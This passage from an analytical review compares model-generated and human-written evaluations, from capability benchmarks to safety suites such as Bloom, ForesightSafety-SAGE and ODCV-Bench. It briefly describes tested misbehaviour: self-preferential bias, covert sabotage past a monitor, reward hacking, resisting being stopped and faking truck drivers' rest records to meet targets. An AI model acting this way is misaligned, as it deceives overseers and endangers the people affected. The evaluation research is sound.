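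To test the tool, the researchers used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each subject took under five minutes and cost less than $2. Eight models then answered both the original and the new questions. The new questions were harder, so the scores didn't match, but the two versions ranked the models in the same order when each model's scores were averaged over the subjects (rho = 1.00).

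The number in the paper's abstract compares averages. Across all 56 combinations of subject and model, rho was 0.30 and Pearson's *r* was 0.38. The paper also counts seven averages for eight models without explaining the difference. With seven models, a random order would match perfectly only once in 5,040 times, so the agreement on averages is very unlikely to be luck.

Averaging helps for two reasons. It reduces noise, because errors in different subjects partly cancel. If the errors in the seven subjects are independent, averaging divides their typical size by √7, or about 2.6. It also removes differences in difficulty between subjects, which can lower a pooled correlation even if the models' order is perfect in every subject. Suppose that three models get these scores on the original and then the generated questions:

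| | Astronomy | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Model S | 60%, 50% | 62%, 20% |
| Model T | 70%, 55% | 72%, 25% |
| Model U | 80%, 60% | 82%, 30% |

The order is the same in both subjects and for the averages. But rho over all six pairs is only 0.20, because the generated anatomy questions are much harder than the generated astronomy questions, while the originals are about equally hard. So neither the 0.30 nor the 1.00 for YourBench shows how well the tool ranks models within a subject. Someone who wants the best model for anatomy needs the correlation for anatomy.

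Some of the extra difficulty may come from faulty questions, because even a model that knows its subject will lose points on a question that has no clear answer. In a separate check on about 2,000 questions written with the same tool from recent documents, annotators judged about 85% valid.

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, a larger comparison, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had thirteen models write new questions about 100 passages from each of twelve datasets that already had human-written questions. The same models also took the tests. A language model had rewritten most of the original questions to make sense without the passage and had invented wrong options for the multiple-choice format, so the reference wasn't purely human. That may have made the two versions more alike.

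They report Pearson's *r* for scores and Spearman's rho for rankings. "Ensemble" in this table means a mixture of questions from five of the generators.

| Generator and format | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.25 |
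| GPT-4.1 mini, multiple choice | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble, open-ended | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B, open-ended | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Two small Llama models have nearly the same *r*, but one preserves the ranking well and the other hardly at all. The two columns also use different data. Each point behind *r* is one model on one dataset, while rho compares the models' averages over all the datasets. Neither column measures how many points a generated score is off, although Majurski and Matuszek treat *r* as a measure of absolute agreement.

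GPT-4.1 mini produced the lowest *r* because it wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%. More generally, longer questions tended to produce higher scores than the human-written versions, possibly because the extra detail hinted at the answer.

Rank agreement seems to depend on the question format, although Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings don't. For the ensemble, rho drops from 0.91 on multiple-choice questions to 0.61 on open-ended ones, and it also drops for ten of the thirteen single generators. With thirteen models, the intervals are about 0.70 to 0.97 and 0.07 to 0.87, so the ensemble's drop alone could be chance. The ten other drops aren't independent evidence, since the same models took every test, but they make chance a less plausible explanation.

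They also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from free textbooks. Although the new questions didn't cover the same topics as the originals, *r* was still 0.78 and rho 0.83. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of these questions by hand and found 111 to be sound, with a correct answer. An error rate of 7.5% hardly matters for separating a weak model from a strong one, but it is a problem for distinguishing between scores of 94% and 97%.

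### Valid questions that turn out easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found that better questions did not give better agreement. They rebuilt two reading tests that crowd workers had written with some care: CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP, which requires counting, comparing or calculating with quantities in a passage.

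GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions from prompts that the researchers had refined over several rounds. In the final samples, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid. To compare models, the researchers kept only valid questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They also asked 16 researchers in the field to compare generated items with human-written ones, and these judges often preferred the generated items for following the guidelines more closely.

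Then five models took both versions. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP, both in percent.

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

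Every score is higher on the generated versions of CondaQA and DROP. On CondaQA the average rise is only 7 points, but GPT-4o moves from last to first, and rho between the two rankings is −0.3. On DROP the average rise is 21 points, and the ranking is exactly the same. Both results come from the same generator and the same set of models.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write *e* for a model's error, meaning its generated score minus its reference score. For two models, 1 and 2,

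generated gap = reference gap + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

When two models are compared, an error of any size cancels out if both share it. On DROP, the errors range from 17 to 24 points, so they differ by less than 8 points between models, while the original scores span 24. On CondaQA, the errors range from 0.4 to 14.3 points, a difference of 14, while the original scores span only 11.

Gill and colleagues conclude from CondaQA that synthetic evaluations can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. "Reliably" is fair because one of two tests failed, but the original CondaQA ranking is itself uncertain. The original accuracies are all consistent with a sample of 116 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points, and four of the five models are within 7 points of one another. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points on the CondaQA questions it had written, so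 a bias towards its own questions doesn't explain the new order.

Results are similar on CondaQA's stricter score, which counts a group as passed only if the model answers the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. Llama 3.3 70B had the best pass rate of any model on the human-written groups, at 51.2%, and the worst on the generated ones, at 36.4%, so the generated version isn't easier for every model on every measure.

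The more recent *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also found uneven shifts. It tests models as graders of mathematical proofs and scores them by how closely their marks match the reference marks, with 1 as perfect agreement. Models scored 0.07 higher on synthetic proofs than on a human-curated set, and results on the two sets correlated at 0.89. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, did clearly worse on the synthetic proofs, so subtracting 0.07 from every synthetic score would widen the gap between its two scores.

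Averages over models can hide differences in individual models' scores. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of how models answer questions from retrieved company documents, compares 13 models on 27 natural conflicts and 282 synthetic ones. On average, the models recognised 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the synthetic ones, and the paper treats the lack of a significant difference as a successful replication. But the test only compares averages, so one model could score 20 points too high and another 20 points too low without affecting the result. On faithfulness to the documents, even the averages differ, at 0.83 for natural conflicts and 0.68 for synthetic ones.

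### Search and library catalogues

Search engine researchers have long used test collections, which consist of documents, queries and judgments about which documents are relevant to each query. People disagree about relevance, so a search engine's score depends partly on who made the judgments, and the field has traditionally valued a collection for ranking systems in the right order.

Language models can now write any of the three parts, of which the judgments are the most controversial. Majurski and Matuszek use models as judges throughout their study, but they say such judges still have limits in assessing relevance, and cite Ian Soboroff's 2025 article *Don't use LLMs to make relevance judgments*.

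*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by first giving the generator Library of Congress labels, such as a subject and a genre, and then having it write a document to fit them. The collection contains 62,899 of these documents. In the search task, one document serves as the query, and other documents with the same label count as relevant.

Bommarito compared SHELF with two human-written collections: passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and LCSHBench, a set of catalogue records from three American universities. He ran 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare, on three tasks based on subject labels, and 25 models on a fourth.

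| Task | Rho with Gutenberg | Rho with LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying documents | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Retrieving related documents | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Clustering documents | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Telling whether two documents share a subject | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The classification results were already known for a smaller group of models. Before the other three tasks were run, the standard for agreement was set at a rho of at least 0.6 with an interval entirely above zero, and all three met it. The four tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

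The agreement between the two human-written collections also gives a ceiling for SHELF's agreement with them. Their rankings on the classification task agree at 0.96, higher than SHELF's agreement with either one, though the intervals overlap. SHELF's absolute scores differ much more. The average F1 over 21 models is 0.80 on SHELF, 0.43 on Gutenberg and 0.52 on LCSHBench. SHELF's average is 37 points above Gutenberg's and 27 above LCSHBench's, while the two human-written collections differ by 9 points.

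One reason for the gap is that model-written documents tend to name their own subject. In the first 200 words, 19% of SHELF documents contain the name of their subject class, compared with 6% of Gutenberg passages. Bommarito deleted each document's label words, including its topic and genre, and ran the models again. The average SHELF score fell by 3.4 points, and the models' ranking barely changed (rho = 0.99). The label words explain only a small part of the gap.

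Some search models may favour machine-written text. Bommarito cites earlier work in which neural search systems ranked it well above equivalent human text. Even in a collection written entirely by machines, where no human text competes, some models may handle the style better than others. He accepts that this could affect SHELF's rankings by an unknown amount.

### Cheap substitutes for coding benchmarks

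The generators discussed so far imitated the format of their reference tests. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the harder job of building a short, cheap test that ranks models as an expensive one does. The expensive tests were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems to fix, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

Five agents each built a substitute for each of the two tests, making ten benchmarks of 40 to 65 tasks. An agent had up to 16 hours. It could read the reference scores and transcripts of seven models, test questions on them, and rewrite the questions and the scoring program any number of times. Zhu and colleagues then collected new answers from those seven models and three the agent hadn't seen.

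The synthetic benchmarks mostly failed to reproduce the models' rankings. Rho ranged from −0.19 to 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced the best result on each test. On average across the ten benchmarks, 53% of model pairs were in the right order, compared with about half for guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench Verified gave the most accurate scores, off by only 3 points on average, but its rho was 0.14.

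If the reference scores are close together, giving every model roughly the average score produces a small error but no useful ranking. The agents knew the target scores of seven models and controlled the scoring program, so they could move all the scores closer to the targets without making the benchmark better at distinguishing good models from bad ones. Scores on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark were spread less than half as widely as those on the original.

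Tuning a generated benchmark to known models can also produce an order that doesn't generalise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified ordered 14 of 20 pairs correctly among the seven familiar models, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included an unfamiliar one. Anyone who adjusts a generated benchmark to match a reference should therefore hold out some models for the final check.

These results probably understate how well generated benchmarks generally match human-written ones. The agents had to replace long practical tasks with questions that a model can answer in one response, which may require different skills.

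### When the order holds

The size of the score error is a poor predictor of whether the ranking will hold. These are some of the clearest cases. Errors are means, except in the rows on intent detection and names, which use the root mean squared difference.

| Generated benchmark | Models | Score error | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified substitute by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 | 3 points | 0.14 |
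| SNIPS, intent detection | 6 | under 7 points | 0.94 |
| Names in literature, partly matching | 6 | under 7 points | 0.60 |
| CondaQA | 5 | 7 points | −0.3 |
| DROP | 5 | 21 points | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified substitute by Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 22 points | 0.59 |
| ATIS, intent detection | 6 | 24 points | 0.94 |
| SHELF classification, against Gutenberg | 24 | 37 points | 0.87 |

A wide spread of ability among the models is a better sign that rankings will agree, as it is when comparing human-written benchmarks. When Bommarito removed three weak models from his comparison, the lowest rank correlation (rho) between SHELF and a human-written collection fell from 0.77 to 0.66. He also compared two tasks within SHELF, classification by subject and by genre, and found that rho rose from 0.45 over the first nine models to finish, all of them small, to 0.82 over all 24.

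Rankings also tend to be preserved when scores are averaged over subjects or datasets, as in YourBench and in Majurski and Matuszek's multiple-choice results. These rankings apply only to the average.

The type of task also seems to matter, but the evidence for this is thinner. Agreement is generally good when a model picks a label or an option. It is worse when the model marks names in a text or writes an open-ended answer, or when the generated task stands in for a long piece of programming. CondaQA is an exception, because agreement is worse even though most of its answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". These studies also differ in their generators, references and models, so the type of task may not cause the difference.

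Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging over several generators. Majurski and Matuszek's results support this for multiple-choice questions, where the ensemble preserved the order better than twelve of the thirteen single generators. On open-ended questions, three single generators did better than the ensemble, and Maheshwari and colleagues' average had a rho of 0.20 on partly matching political names, while Llama 3 70B alone reached 0.71. Mixing generators mainly protects against picking a bad one, which could mean a rho of 0.25 in the multiple-choice results. Without a human-written reference, a tester would have no easy way to know that a generator was bad.

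## Do generated conversations and agent tasks agree with human-made ones?

Tests of conduct are harder to compare than capability benchmarks because they rarely have correct answers or large human-written reference sets. Direct comparisons between a generated safety suite and a human-made one seem to be scarce, and the closest ones provide much more evidence about how models rank than about their rates. Ordinary agent tasks, such as helping a customer change an order, are easier to check because a real person can take the simulated customer's place.

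### Bloom and the Sonnet 4.5 system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing, includes a test of self-preferential bias. A model has this bias if it tends to favour itself when it is supposed to be a neutral judge. For example, a model might have to choose the best of several equally good abstracts for a research paper, one of which is labelled as its own work. The card reports that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models.

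Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to generate three suites of 50 rollouts per model for the same behaviour. They describe the resulting ranking of the four models as "similar" to the card's in one place and as the same in another. If the rankings are the same, that is modest evidence of rank agreement, since a random ordering of four models would match 1 time in 24.

The comparison can't test rate agreement because the card and Bloom report different measures. The card reports how much, in percent, a model's preference for an option changes when the option is tied to the model's identity. Bloom reports the proportion of rollouts in which the model favoured itself.

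Suppose a model picks a certain abstract in 25% of runs when it is unlabelled, and in 30% when it is labelled as the model's own. That is a relative increase of 20%. Bloom can't measure such an increase because it has no unlabelled runs. Its judge reads only conversations in which the model knows which option is its own, and scores how strongly the model favoured itself. A Bloom elicitation rate of 40% for this model would therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 20% figure. Both numbers should rise as a model becomes more biased, so they can still be compared by how they rank models.

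The two tests are also closely related, because Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts in the style of the card's evaluation. In that evaluation, the model sees several items, one marked as its own, and has to pick the best. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1, which ran Bloom, tended to invent a different kind of scenario. Gupta and colleagues consider that kind equally valid, but it produced the behaviour less often. The matching order therefore shows that Bloom can extend a human-designed test to new scenarios, but it's weaker evidence that a suite generated from a description alone would rank the models as a human-made suite does.

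### How much of the order is stable

Gupta and colleagues then changed Bloom's settings one at a time and used Kendall's W to measure how consistently Bloom ranked the four models. They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the length of the conversation, but more sensitive to the evaluator's reasoning effort (how much the model running Bloom thinks before it acts).

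W is hard to interpret here because Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate under nearly all settings. One model that always comes last produces a high W by itself. With four models,

W = 0.6 + 0.4W′

where W′ is the agreement on the order of the other three. If those three were in random order each time, W′ would average 1/*m* over *m* settings. The last column of the table gives the W that would result on average.

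| Setting changed | Values tried | Kendall's W | Average for random orders | Average if only the lowest model is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the seed | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Maximum length | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Evaluator's effort | four levels | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

If Sonnet 4.5 was lowest throughout, the values of 0.66 and 0.63 are no higher than a random order of the other three models (Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) would give. Bloom's finding that Sonnet 4.5 is the least biased is therefore fairly stable, but there is no sign that its ranking of the other three is. The match with the card may have depended partly on the settings Gupta and colleagues happened to use.

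The formula also shows that W is at least 0.6 if one model is strictly lowest every time. W is 0.38 for evaluator effort, so Sonnet 4.5 must have tied with or ranked above another model at some level of effort. A W of 0.38 corresponds to an average Spearman's rho of 0.17 between pairs of effort levels, compared with 0.58 between pairs of example counts and 0.51 between pairs of conversation lengths.

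Adding a single example also raised the rates for all four models, and further examples of the same kind added little. Conversations longer than one turn tended to lower the rates, because a model that had first favoured itself could later reverse that choice. A researcher could therefore get quite different rates for self-preferential bias with the same definition of the behaviour and the same models.

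When the settings stay the same, Bloom's rates are much more repeatable. For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues generated three suites for each of 16 models and four behaviours, and the standard deviation of the rates across the three was mostly small. This is good evidence that the rates are repeatable, but rates from three suites with the same seed can all be too high or too low by the same amount.

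The other three published benchmarks also have human-made counterparts. For instance, the sabotage suite imitates SHADE-Arena, a set of 17 environments in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Bloom's seed included two SHADE-Arena transcripts. Gupta and colleagues call their generated suites "equivalent" to such benchmarks but don't check this by comparing the models' results. They regard such comparisons as unreliable.

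### Models altered on purpose

Gupta and colleagues had no known true rate to compare against, so they tested whether Bloom could detect a difference they had created themselves. They wrote ten system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that each gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 an odd habit, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more cheerful. Bloom then ran 50 rollouts on each altered model and 50 on the same model without the prompt, and repeated this three times. The judge couldn't see the system prompt.

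Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the original for every one of the ten habits except self-promotion, with or without example transcripts. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the original model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one. If they are right, the fault was in the experiment rather than in Bloom.

This tests whether Bloom can put two models in the right order. It is an easy test because a model instructed to behave in a certain way should differ a lot from one without those instructions, so passing it doesn't show that Bloom could separate two ordinary models with rates of 10% and 15%. It also doesn't test whether Bloom's rates are accurate. The model prompted to show "contextual optimism" scored 7 or more in 24% of its rollouts, but nobody knows how often a model with that prompt should show the habit, so 24% could be exactly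 right or far too low.

The model that plays the user strongly affects these results. Gupta and colleagues had four models run the same scenarios for some of the habits, with Opus 4.1 judging each time. For growing cheerfulness, the average scores of the altered and original models differed by only about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversation, but by about 6 points when the other three did. A researcher using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models hardly differed.

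Gupta and colleagues checked one part of Bloom, the judge, against human scores. They scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1's scores agreed most closely with theirs, with a rho of 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5's with 0.75. Both models probably had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes.

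Rho can't detect a judge that consistently scores too high, yet one extra point would lift every 6 to the threshold of 7, where it counts as a case of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently on low and high scores, which is reassuring for the elicitation rate, but 40 transcripts are too few to measure a small bias around the threshold.

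### A suite with both human-written and generated scenarios

A better test of the effect of authorship would be a single suite in which people wrote some scenarios and a model wrote the rest, with the same models, judge and scoring rules for both. The researchers would only need to report results for the two parts separately.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* comes close to answering this question. Its suite covers 16 categories of risk, such as reward hacking (exploiting a metric instead of doing the task) and failure to stop when told to. Human experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each category, or 112 "seeds" in all. GPT-5.4 used these seeds and a written specification of each category to generate 100 candidates per category. A filter for quality and variety kept 60 per category, or 960 in all. Both groups are spread evenly over the 16 categories, so a difference between them can't come from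 one group having a larger share of its scenarios in the harder categories.

The paper doesn't compare the two groups directly, but it reports the share of each model's episodes that a judge labelled unsafe. It gives this rate for the seeds alone in an analysis of whether safe models are also useful. Elsewhere it gives rates by category for the whole suite, which can be averaged for each model.

| Model | 112 human-written seeds, GPT-5.4 as judge | All 1,072 scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
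|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 69% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 79% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 89% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on the seeds and on the whole suite. Only two pairs of neighbours swap places (the two Claude models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini), so rho is 0.99. The models' rates range from 1% to 93%, and such a wide range makes a high rho easy to get. But rho is still 0.9 among the five models with rates between 56% and 69% on the seeds. The seeds make up a tenth of the whole suite, so the overlap raises the agreement slightly.

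The rates differ by 5 points on average, but the two columns come from different judges, so the difference is hard to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick labelled Sonnet 4.6 unsafe in 88% of the episodes on resisting correction, and those episodes account for more than a third of its 14% overall unsafe rate. Averaged over four judges, Sonnet 4.6's rate on the whole suite is below 10%. Much of its apparent rise from 1% to 14% therefore comes from the judge rather than the generated scenarios.

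Across all twelve models, an average of 53.6% of episodes on the human-written seeds were unsafe, compared with the paper's headline figure of 47.1% for the whole suite. GPT-5.4 judged the seeds. If it also produced the headline figure, as the paper's description of the metric suggests, the generated scenarios alone must average 46.3%, about 7 points lower than the human-written ones. But the average for the whole suite is 54.3% when Llama 4 Maverick is the judge. Since changing the judge can move the average by the same 7 points, this difference in rates is less certain than the agreement on the models' order.

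Even the order of the models needs some caution. GPT-5.4 based the generated scenarios on the human-written seeds, so the two groups might be expected to rank models similarly. It also played the person who pressures the agent in both groups, although a human-written message could open the conversation. The comparison therefore tests the effect of who wrote the situation and doesn't show whether a model can replace a person in the conversation.

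Publishing the same table for the 960 generated scenarios, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, would show whether their rates agree with those of the human-written scenarios in this suite. A split by unsafe tool calls would be even better, because the software records these without a judge. The same analysis could be applied to other suites with mixed authorship, such as *Pressure Reveals Character*.

### How large a difference would mean something

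*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, another benchmark of agents' conduct. It has 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent manages a fleet of trucks and can reach its on-time delivery target by faking the drivers' rest records. The paper doesn't identify who or what wrote the scenarios, so it can't show whether authorship matters, but it does help to show how big a difference between two groups of scenarios would have to be to be meaningful.

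The current version of the paper gives each scenario's violation rate, pooled across twelve models. The rate was 0% for four scenarios and 83% for two others, and the standard deviation between scenarios is 26 points. With that much variation, the pooled rates of two random halves of the 40 scenarios would typically differ by 6 or 7 points, and by more than 16 points about one time in twenty. So even if people had written 20 of the scenarios and a model the other 20, a 10-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

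A larger suite makes smaller differences detectable. If the scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* vary as much as those in ODCV-Bench, a gap of more than 5 points between its 112 seeds and 960 generated scenarios would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The estimated gap of 7 points is therefore probably not chance, although the uncertainty about the judge remains.

ODCV-Bench also shows how much wording alone can change rates and rankings. Each scenario has two versions with identical files and tools. The "incentivized" version only states the target, while the "mandated" version demands that the agent meet it. A model's rate differed by 7 points on average between the versions, and the two rankings of the twelve models correlate with a rho of 0.85.

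GPT-5.1-Chat alone scored the runs in the paper's first version, from December 2025, but a panel of four newer models replaced it in the current version. The current version reports enough to recover panel scores for all twelve original models. Their rates are 8 points lower on average than in the first version, and rho between the old and new rankings is 0.90. Some of the runs or scenarios may also have changed, so the change of judges may not explain all of the differences.

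| What changed | Benchmark | Average change in a model's rate | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the demand | ODCV-Bench | 7 points | 0.85 |
| Mainly the judge | ODCV-Bench | 8 points | 0.90 |
| Seeds to whole suite, and the judge | *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 5 points | 0.99 |

All three comparisons cover twelve models. The differences in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* are small compared with the ordinary effects of rewording a prompt or replacing a judge. A 7-point difference in rates between a generated suite and a human-written one shouldn't be blamed on the generator unless the judge and the wording were the same.

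A single model's rate can change much more than the average, however. Llama 4 Maverick's violation rate fell from 34% under the old judge to 16% under the new panel, yet it remained the third-lowest. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate rose only from 39% to 40%, but it went from sixth-lowest to tenth-lowest because other models' rates fell below it.

Li and colleagues also show why comparing models on the same scenarios is easier than estimating a rate. They repeatedly drew 40 scenarios at random from their own 40, allowing repeats, and recomputed the results. The 95% interval for the violation rate is 49% to 76% for Grok 4.20 and 30% to 58% for Qwen3.6-27B. These intervals overlap, but it may still be possible to tell which model is worse, because both were tested on the same scenarios.

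But a draw with many difficult scenarios tends to raise both models' violation rates. When Li and colleagues computed the difference between the models within each draw, the interval ran from 5 to 33 points in favour of Qwen. Qwen's lower rate is therefore reasonably well established, even though each model's rate is uncertain by more than 10 points either way. Li and colleagues state that their intervals don't estimate how often such incidents would happen in deployment.

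However, scenarios don't always separate models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-27B both had rates of 43.8%, and the interval for their difference runs from −16 to 16 points. If a generated suite put one well ahead of the other, we couldn't use the human-written suite to tell whether that ranking was wrong.

### When a model plays the user

Bloom and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* both use a model to play the user talking to the model under test. Many tests of ordinary agent tasks also use a model to play the user, such as a customer who might ask an agent to cancel an order or change a booking. For these tests, researchers can recruit people to play the customer, give them the same tasks and compare the results. This would be much harder for tests where the user is delusional.

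*Lost in Simulation* tests rate agreement by measuring the calibration error between simulated and human users. This error is the gap between an agent's success rates with the two groups on the same tasks. If simulated users are well calibrated, tasks on which an agent succeeds 70% of the time with them have a success rate of about 70% with people too. The error matters to anyone who wants to know how often an agent will satisfy real customers' requests. Even a large error may not change the ranking of two agents if it affects both equally.

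*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* is larger, with 31 simulators (models playing the user) and 451 people on 165 tasks. It also measures level, meaning how closely each simulator matches people. A study with this many simulators can also rank them, which helps testers choose a good one, but this is different from ranking agents. Even the most lifelike simulator might still favour one agent over another, and testers could only find this out by comparing several agents with both simulated and human users.

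In *UserProxyBench*, one agent's mean score on the same tasks ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated user changed. This 15-point difference is about twice the average effect of changing the wording or the judge in ODCV-Bench. Because the comparison covers only one agent, it shows that the simulator can change scores but not whether it changes how agents rank.

Because of this range, published scores from tests with different simulated users can't safely be combined into one ranking. If a second agent scores 0.72 with one simulated user, the first agent is 8 points better with its most favourable simulator (0.80) and 8 points worse with its least favourable (0.64). Running both agents with the same simulator removes whatever part of the simulator's effect they share. The range doesn't show which score is right, because the simulator that produces 0.80 may be more or less like a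 person than the one that produces 0.64.

*GAUGE* compares judges' ranking of 25 agents with a ranking by verifiable reward, a score that software can compute by checking whether the agent completed the task. The two rankings had a rho of 0.94, with a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.97. This is much stronger evidence of rank agreement than Bloom's match over four models, but the reference is different. A verifiable reward shows whether the agent completed the task, not whether it would have done as well with a human user, so the 0.94 supports the judges more than the simulation.

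In *GAUGE*, user satisfaction was unrelated to task success. An agent could presumably be pleasant to deal with but fail to cancel an order. Validating a generated suite on task success therefore gives a tester no grounds for trusting how it ranks agents on user satisfaction. Similarly, one Bloom seed's success at ranking models on self-preferential bias is little evidence that its rankings on sabotage or delusional sycophancy are accurate.

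## Why do rates shift when the order of models holds, and when does the order break?

If a generated suite's scenarios are more provocative than the human-written ones, every model's rate will probably be higher, but the models can still rank in the same order. The order changes when the generated scenarios affect some models more than others. A short formula separates the two effects.

### The same push for every model

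Let *p* be a model's behaviour rate on a suite. The odds of the behaviour are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rate of 4% means odds of 4 to 96. The simplest model of a rate uses the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = propensity + pull

Propensity is the model's tendency to show the behaviour, and pull is how strongly the suite provokes it. Exam researchers use the same formula, called the Rasch model, with a student's ability in place of propensity and a question's easiness in place of pull.

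An evaluation measures only the sum of a model's propensity and the suite's pull, so one suite has to serve as the zero point. If the human-written suite from the first invented example has a pull of 0, each model's propensity is its log-odds on that suite. Suite X, which has the right order but inflated rates, is the same suite with a pull of 2.

| Model | Human-written suite | Log-odds | Log-odds plus 2 | Suite X |
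|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | −3.18 | −1.18 | 24% |
| B | 5% | −2.94 | −0.94 | 28% |
| C | 6% | −2.75 | −0.75 | 32% |
| D | 7% | −2.59 | −0.59 | 36% |
| E | 40% | −0.41 | 1.59 | 83% |

Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. This raises model A's odds from 4:96 to about 30:96, and model E's from 40:60 to about 296:60. Suite X's error is the same for every model in log-odds, although it looks irregular in percentage points and as a ratio.

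A real suite has many scenarios, some with much more pull than others, and a model's rate is its average over all of them. The order still can't change as long as the formula holds for each scenario. If E has a higher propensity than D, E has a higher rate on every scenario and therefore a higher average on any mixture of them. Replacing severe scenarios with mild ones can cut every model's rate to a fraction of what it was, but only sampling noise can make two models swap places.

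### When people remake a test by hand

This pattern also appears in tests that no language model wrote. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, and had crowd workers select them under the original instructions.

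Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The rankings hardly changed. Among 65 ImageNet models, the first fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Four of the CIFAR-10 models show what log-odds add. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| CIFAR-10 model | Original test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
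|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.99 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.86 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 |

The weakest model loses more than four times as many points as the best model. The drops are much more similar in log-odds, although the best model has the largest drop on that scale. A single change in difficulty explains most of this pattern.

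Recht and colleagues propose a similar formula, in which the chance of a right answer depends on a model's skill minus the image's difficulty. They use the normal distribution instead of log-odds, and they let difficulty vary from image to image. If difficulty is normally distributed, accuracies on the two test sets fall on a straight line once converted to the normal scale. The slope is

√(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

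where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of difficulty on the old and new tests. The slope is always positive, so the order never changes, but a test with more varied items brings the models closer together on that scale. They present this as one way the pattern could arise, not as the true explanation.

They also tested how much image selection matters by building three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos. The sets differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that an image fitted its label.

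| Average share of workers who selected the image | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

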